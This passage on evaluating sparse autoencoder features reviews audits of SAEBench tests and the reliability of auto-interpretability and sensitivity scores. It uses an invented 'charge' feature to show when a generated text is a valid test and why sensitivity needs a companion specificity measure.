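The third audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), examined whether the tests in SAEBench can be used to distinguish good SAEs from bad ones. Chanin reran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. He then compared test scores with how well 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench data had recovered the known true features. He also tracked four real SAEs through training to see whether the differences between them were larger than the noise.

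Two tests, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), failed. SCR trains a classifier on data in which two attributes always go together, such as profession and gender, then switches off the features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. TPP switches off the features that matter most for recognising one profession and checks whether the other professions remain recognisable.

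| Test | Variation between reruns | Correlation with true quality | Differences between SAEs, relative to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 3–7% | −0.64 to +0.65 | 1.5–3.9 |
| TPP | 3–39% | About 0 at the standard setting | 1.1–3.9 |
| Sparse probing (5 datasets) | 0.3–1.2% | +0.49 to +0.87 | 1.8–4.2 |
| Sparse probing (113 datasets) | 0.2% | Not tested | 5–7 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.5% | Not testable | 1.8 |

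Sparse probing measures how well a handful of features can classify texts. A perfect SAE, built from the true features, scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When the tests switched off 500 features at a time, both SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on, as if training made the SAEs worse.

The average auto-interpretability score over 1,000 features varied little between reruns, with a standard deviation of only 0.004. This is consistent with van der Ben and colleagues, because independent errors of 0.1 in each feature's score would produce an error of about 0.003 in the average. But the score separated different SAEs only weakly, and Chanin could not compare it with known answers because synthetic data contain no text to describe.

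Chanin also shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each feature fired as before but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. The auto-interpretability score stayed at 0.790.

### What applies to sensitivity scores

That last result applies fully to sensitivity scores. Whether a feature fires depends on the encoder, so shuffling the decoder would not change any of them. A feature could score 1.0 and still contribute nonsense to the reconstruction.

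Here too, average scores are probably stable while individual features' scores are unstable. A single feature's score is already uncertain because it rests on only ten texts, and drawing new examples could add to that uncertainty. The generator is given 15 passages, much as a description-writing model is, and the draw of such passages was among the largest sources of instability for auto-interpretability. Tian and colleagues took their passages from OpenWebText for the SAEBench SAEs and from the Pile for Gemma Scope. This doesn't affect comparisons within either collection of SAEs, but a difference in scores between the two collections could come partly from the text.

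Unstable auto-interpretability scores may also have weakened their correlation with sensitivity in the 2025 study. If SAEBench's score for a feature were as unstable as detection was on Pythia under new draws, an underlying correlation of about 0.57 would be measured as 0.24, the value Tian and colleagues found. The two scores may therefore be more closely related than they appear. Nobody has measured the ICC of SAEBench's score on these features, so the underlying correlation could be anywhere between 0.24 and 0.57.

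The shortcuts that Chen found don't affect sensitivity scores, because a computer checks whether the feature fired and there is no judge that could guess the answer. They also don't affect the auto-interpretability scores in the 2025 study, since SAEBench shows its judge passages without marks. The nearest equivalent problem for sensitivity scores is a feature that fires on almost any text. Researchers could detect this by running each feature on texts written for a different feature, where it should rarely fire. This check is similar to Chen's swapping of descriptions.

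When Chen recomputed activations on short passages, their median correlation with Neuronpedia's was 0.98 with the start-of-text marker and 0.08 without it. Generated texts are also short, so two laboratories could get very different sensitivity scores from the same texts if only one included the marker.

Results from synthetic data also add to the suspicion that SAEs with a higher L0 have higher sensitivity partly because their features fire too readily. In four of the five types of SAE that Chanin trained, a higher L0 made features fire too often, so they matched the true firings less well overall.

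### Repeat runs that would test the score

A useful first step would be to repeat the test without changing anything. Otherwise, researchers might blame a new generator for differences caused only by sampling error. Suppose true sensitivities average 0.86 with a standard deviation of 0.1. With ten independent texts per feature, the ICC between two identical runs would be only about 0.48, which van der Ben and colleagues would call poor. With 100 texts per feature, it would be 0.90.

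Tian and colleagues found GPT-4.1-mini comparable to GPT-4.1, but GPT-4.1-nano inadequate, so a generator can be too small, and beyond some size a larger one may not help. However, they report sensitivity scores for only one of the three models, and similar texts don't guarantee similar scores. Van der Ben and colleagues found that descriptions from different runs were very similar by automatic measures even when their scores differed substantially. All three of Tian and colleagues' generators also come from OpenAI and may write in similar ways, so a model from another company would be a stronger test of whether scores depend on the generator.

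The wording of the prompt can matter. Tian and colleagues describe only one change to it, adding a description of the feature, and this lowered the firing rate. Two obvious variations to test are dropping the request for texts that "strongly activate" the feature and ruling out texts that begin with the target token.

Testing how much a feature's score depends on its 15 examples requires new text. Ten of the 15 are the strongest activations in the sample, so drawing again from the same 2 million tokens would change only the other five. New text would also change which features qualify, since a feature with a 90% chance of qualifying in one sample has only about an 81% chance of qualifying in both of two samples.

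Researchers could combine these changes to see whether they interact. Two generators, two prompts and two draws make eight versions of the test, or 4,000 queries for 500 features. For average scores, Chanin's method gives a simple threshold. If five reruns on one SAE have a standard deviation of $s$, a difference between single runs on two SAEs is reliable at the 95% level when

$$|\Delta| > 3.93\,s$$

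The gap of about 0.07 between the narrowest and widest Gemma Scope SAEs would pass if $s$ were below 0.018. The gaps of about 0.02 between SAEs of the same width would pass only if $s$ were 0.005 or less. However, a consistent trend across several SAEs is better evidence than the gap between any one pair.

Repeat runs can show that a score is stable, but checking directly whether it is correct requires known concepts, as Zhang and Wang (2026) note in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*. SynthSAEBench provides synthetic activations with known concepts but no text, so a language model can't write test cases for it. Researchers could instead draw ten new activation vectors that contain the true feature, and compare the share on which the SAE feature fires with its sensitivity over the whole dataset. This would test the sampling and the filters, but not the language model that generates the texts.

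To test the generator, researchers could build an artificial text detector with known faults. For instance, a program could fire on the word "resource" in writing about software but skip a random 30% of those passages. If the generator works correctly, the score should average 0.7.

However, a success on one kind of synthetic data may not generalise. When Chanin changed how often the true features fired and how much their strength varied, the correlation between SCR and true quality ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. These figures are rough because most variants of the data had only five trained SAEs. Even so, a sensitivity test would also need checking on more than one synthetic dataset.

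## When a generated text is a valid test of a feature

A sensitivity score can stay the same with every generator and prompt and still be wrong, if the test texts lack something the feature needs. Checking for this requires knowing what property the feature tracks, which nobody knows in advance. Each of the five designs in the earlier sections therefore needs some other basis for saying that a text has the property:

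| Design | Source of the text | Basis for saying it has the property | What a silent feature can mean | What the design can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from a neuron's description (Huang and colleagues) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4's description, plus a manual check | The neuron doesn't track the described concept, or the description is too broad | Misses on uses of the concept that GPT-3.5 doesn't write |
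| Filtered real text (Anthropic) | A corpus | Claude's rating against a label | The feature misses relevant text, the label is too broad, or the rating is wrong | Misses on concepts too rare to appear in the sample |
| Texts from a feature's description (EleutherAI and later scores) | A language model | The description | The feature is unreliable, the description is wrong, or the text doesn't fit it | Misses outside a narrow description |
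| Texts from activating examples (Tian and colleagues) | GPT-4.1-mini | Resemblance to the examples, plus human ratings of a sample | The feature is unreliable, or the text lacks a condition that nobody noticed | Misses on kinds of text absent from the examples |
| Paraphrases written to make a feature fail (Ma and colleagues) | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini's own judgement | The feature depends on wording, or the paraphrase lost the reasoning | How often the feature misses ordinary text |

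### Who decides that a text has the property

A sensitivity score depends as much on the rule for deciding which texts are valid as on the feature. For example, if a text counts as valid only when the feature fires on it, every score is 1, because no text can count as a miss.

Researchers can drift into judging whether a text is valid by whether the feature fires on it. Suppose that a feature fires on 4 of 10 texts, and a researcher rereads only the six failures and discards three as unsuitable. The score rises from 0.40 to 0.57 (4 of 7), even if the four successes would have looked just as unsuitable. Rewriting a feature's description until the texts generated from it make the feature fire has a similar effect.

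A description written beforehand avoids this circularity, but any errors in it affect the score. The feature for "under someone's belt" did badly on generated texts because its description was only "belt". Even a correct description can be ambiguous. Huang and colleagues remark that explanations "often need their own explanations", and point out that "between 2000 and 2003" may or may not include 2000 and 2003. They chose to include both years, so a neuron that fires only on 2001 and 2002 has a sensitivity of 0.5 instead of 1.

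Tian and colleagues instead count a generated text as valid if it resembles the activating examples. The score then depends on which differences people notice, and a feature may respond to a difference they overlook.

### A feature that needs a named court

In a hypothetical case, a feature fires on the word "charge" in its legal sense, but only if the text has already mentioned a court. All 15 activating examples mention one, but readers miss this pattern because they focus on the crimes and accusations. The generator also fails to identify it, and only 4 of its 10 texts mention a court before the word "charge".

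| Kind of text | Invented example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Activating example | "Leeds Crown Court heard that he denied the **charge** of theft" | Fires |
| Generated, with a court | "She appeared at the Old Bailey on a **charge** of fraud" | Fires |
| Generated, without a court | "Prosecutors dropped the **charge** after a witness changed her story" | Silent |

The feature fired on four of the ten generated texts, so its sensitivity score is 0.4. Human raters might well find the six texts on which it did not fire indistinguishable from the examples. However, the four texts on which it fired were the only ones that named a court. The score is therefore low if the feature is described as detecting legal charges, but it would be 1.0 if the description were narrowed to legal charges with a named court and only those four texts were counted.

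The value of 0.4 also depends on the generator, because this feature's score equals $q$, the share of test texts that name a court. If the generator always named a court, the score would be 1. In a corpus where a fifth of legal charges follow a named court, the feature's sensitivity to legal charges would be 0.2.

A careful reader might notice that the legal charge follows a named court in all 15 examples. If only a fifth of legal charges follow a named court, this would almost never happen by chance. But other shared traits can be coincidences. If 100 independent traits each appear in 80% of such passages, about three or four of them will appear in all 15 examples by chance. A generator that preserved every shared trait, as Tian and colleagues instruct in their prompt, would keep these coincidences along with the named court.

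Comparing the texts a feature fired on with those it didn't can also mislead. If a feature fired on four of the ten texts at random, the chance that they were exactly the four that name a court would be 1 in 210. But someone looking for any trait that separates the two groups has many chances to find one. With 50 independent traits, each present in four of the texts, there is a 21% chance that at least one separates the groups perfectly.

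### Adding a court to the silent texts

A direct test is to add a mention of a court to the six texts on which the feature did not fire and change nothing else. "At Leeds Crown Court, prosecutors dropped the charge" still describes a legal charge, so any change in the feature's activation must come from the added words.

Those words also move "charge" further from the start of the text, which could by itself affect whether the feature fires, so the researcher should also try an irrelevant phrase of similar length. The table compares three explanations for the original score. The last column assumes that each rewording gives the feature an independent 40% chance of firing.

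| Edit | If it needs a named court | If it needs more words before "charge" | If it misses at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add "At Leeds Crown Court" to the six silent texts | Fires on 6 | Fires on 6 | Fires on about 2 |
| Add "On a wet Tuesday" to the same six | Fires on 0 | Fires on 6 | Fires on about 2 |
| Replace the court in the other four with as many irrelevant words | Fires on 0 | Fires on 4 | Fires on about 2 |

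A feature that misses at random would have only a 0.4% chance of firing on all six texts with an added court. The researcher should also check that the legal sense of "charge" matters, by confirming that the feature does not fire on "At Leeds Crown Court, she left her phone to charge".

Ma and colleagues made a similar edit by inserting tokens into texts. In one version, they also added the words that usually come before each token, which would be necessary for a feature that fires only in the context of a court. They counted a rise in activation as evidence that a feature was not a reasoning feature, whereas in the "charge" case a rise would show which condition had been missing.

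Tian and colleagues suggest using their generated texts to study the boundary between texts that make a feature fire and texts that don't, but their 2025 study doesn't do this. Editing texts to fall near that boundary may be hard to automate. According to EleutherAI, language models aren't good at consistently writing text that almost contains a concept.

A feature may also fail to fire because of something present in the text. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) found that, on synthetic data with 10 true features, some SAE features that fired on a concept alone stopped firing when the researchers combined it with another concept. Few unexpected features fired in their place. The researchers suggest that a small SAE may mix several concepts in one feature, so that a combination pushes the feature's value below the threshold. The effect was weaker with 50 or 100 true features, especially in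 wider SAEs.

In the "charge" example, the witness might stop the feature from firing in the third text. To test this, the researcher would have to remove the witness instead of adding a court.

### Whether the narrow feature is defective

The feature is certainly a poor tool for finding legal charges. In the corpus described above, it would miss four fifths of them.

The feature's narrowness may also be a product of SAE training. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that when two things often occur together, an SAE can use fewer active features by giving the combination its own feature, such as "red triangle" instead of "red" and "triangle". If the language model represents courts and legal charges separately, a feature that combines them misrepresents the model, however reliably it fires.

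One could defend the feature by arguing that only its label is wrong. Oikarinen and colleagues treat similar cases as errors in the description. They say "bird" is too general a description for a unit that fires only on flying birds. Puri and colleagues likewise ask whether a description matches what a feature encodes, without requiring the feature to match a category people would choose. The language model may also represent charges in court separately from other charges, since different words tend to follow them.

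This defence needs a limit, because every feature is perfectly sensitive to "texts on which this feature fires". A narrower property should count only if people can recognise it without running the feature and the feature fires reliably on new texts that have it. "A legal charge after a named court" could meet both conditions, but a list of the four texts on which the feature happened to fire could not.

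With synthetic data, an SAE feature's score depends on which true features the data contain. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso grade each SAE feature against its closest true feature. Their standard dataset has 16,384 true features, 10,880 of which belong to 128 trees where general features branch into more specific ones. Suppose an SAE feature fires only on legal charges that name a court. If one tree contained both "legal charge" and "legal charge with a named court", the SAE feature could match the specific one and get a perfect score. If the data contained only "legal charge", the same feature would count as missing most instances of its concept.

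Nobody has that list for a real language model. Test texts can therefore show that the feature is narrow, but not whether the model has a matching concept. Calling the feature defective would require evidence from inside the model, for example that the model uses the same direction for all legal charges and the SAE has split it.

### Conditions for a fair test

Tian and colleagues say their method assumes that the examples capture the feature's behaviour, that the generated texts share whatever makes the feature fire, and that those texts are new and varied enough. The "charge" example shows that generated texts can lack what makes a feature fire and still pass a human check.

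A failure counts as a miss only if the text has the property that the examples share, at the right level of generality. For the invented feature, "legal charges" is too broad, and "charges at Leeds Crown Court" is too narrow because a test of that property would not cover other courts. Edits like the ones above can help find the right level before scoring.

The text must also be new. Oikarinen and colleagues apply the same principle to descriptions, and say that researchers should evaluate them on data that wasn't used to write them. Avoiding long copied phrases isn't enough, because changing "theft" to "fraud" in an activating example barely changes the test.

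Enough of the relevant context must come before the target token. "The charge was theft, Leeds Crown Court heard" mentions the court only after the target token, too late for the feature to respond to it. Counting the preceding tokens wouldn't catch every such problem, because a long opening can still leave out the court.

The set of texts must cover the property's range. Ten texts about Leeds Crown Court could each be valid, yet they wouldn't reveal that a feature misses charges at the Supreme Court. Filtered real text keeps a concept's uses in their natural proportions. Researchers who generate texts could instead report a separate score for each kind of court, then weight those scores by how common each kind is in a corpus.

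Finally, nobody should choose the texts by their results. Let $s$ be the feature's true sensitivity, and suppose that researchers keep a share $k_1$ of the texts on which it fires and a share $k_0$ of those on which it doesn't. The expected score is roughly

$$\frac{s\,k_1}{s\,k_1 + (1-s)\,k_0}$$

For a feature that fires on some texts but not all, this equals $s$ only when the two shares are the same. If researchers discard every silent text, $k_0$ is 0 and the score is 1. If they keep only the silent texts, as in a search for counterexamples, the score is 0. The simplest safeguard is to judge every text before running the feature on it, or to hide the results from the judge.

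### Why a sensitivity score needs a specificity score

A feature that fires on every text gets a perfect sensitivity score even in a fair test. It would also pass Tian and colleagues' filters, because it has many activating examples and fires on all of them after shortening. Measuring its specificity reveals the problem, because if one passage in a thousand contains a legal charge, only one in a thousand of the feature's firings is relevant.

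The table compares this feature with the invented "charge" feature. We assume that a fifth of legal charges follow a named court, and that the court is Leeds Crown Court in a tenth of those cases. The last column gives intersection over union, one of the measures that passed both of Oikarinen and colleagues' label tests. It is the number of passages where the feature fires and the property is present, divided by the number where at least one of these is true.

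| Feature | Claimed property | Sensitivity | Specificity | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Charge" feature | Legal charge | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| "Charge" feature | Legal charge after a named court | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Charge" feature | Legal charge after Leeds Crown Court is named | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Fires on everything | Legal charge | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Only the correct description does well on both sensitivity and specificity. Both measures are needed to identify it, because the description that mentions only Leeds does equally well on sensitivity and "legal charge" does equally well on specificity.

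Puri and colleagues show a less extreme case from practice, a feature that responds strongly to "each" but also to many unrelated words. If its strongest activating examples all contained "each", a generator would write more texts with that word, and the feature could score close to 1. Their clarity score would be about 0 for a feature that fires equally strongly on everything.

Their purity score measures specificity more directly. For each possible activation threshold, they calculate what share of the texts above it are relevant. They then average these shares, weighting each by how many more relevant texts are included when the threshold is lowered to that level. A feature gets a low purity score if irrelevant texts activate it as strongly as relevant ones.

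Specificity is harder to add to Tian and colleagues' method, because the method never states what property the feature tracks. One option is to take a random sample of passages on which the feature fires, including weak firings, and ask raters whether they resemble the 15 examples. Overlooking the court would not distort this measure of specificity, because every passage on which the feature fires names a court.

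### Features that are clearer from their effect on output

Some features fire on texts that share no clear pattern. EleutherAI describes one in the small model Pythia that fires on punctuation and on function words, such as prepositions, with no pattern in the preceding words. Llama 3 70B could not explain the feature from its activating examples alone, but succeeded after seeing which next tokens the feature promotes, such as "her", "she" and "herself".

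A generator that imitated this feature's examples would write ordinary sentences full of function words. The share of these sentences on which the feature fired would mean little, because the feature's role is to make certain pronouns more likely. As EleutherAI notes, a judge given the right description would have to predict whether Pythia is about to make a gendered pronoun more likely, which isn't visible in the text.

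Puri and colleagues measure a feature's effect on output with a score called faithfulness. They let the model continue random passages while they set the feature to various strengths, and a second model rates how often the described concept appears. If $R_0$ is the share of continuations with the concept when the feature is switched off, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share at any other strength, then

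$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\ 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

For instance, a rise from 10% to 55% gives a score of 0.5. A feature could score high on this measure and low on sensitivity, or the reverse.

Descriptions based on output also have limits. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that their methods, which list the tokens a feature promotes, may work poorly for features that are hard to express in words, such as those that depend on a token's position. EleutherAI found position-dependent features in GPT-2, but they made up less than 0.1% of the features in any layer.

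Even when a unit fires in a clear pattern, the model may not use it as its description suggests. Huang and colleagues tested this for neurons with prompts such as "The year after 2023 is". They replaced a neuron's value with its value from a prompt about a different year. If the neuron carries the year, the model's answer should change to match the other prompt. They found no evidence that the neurons played the causal role their descriptions implied.
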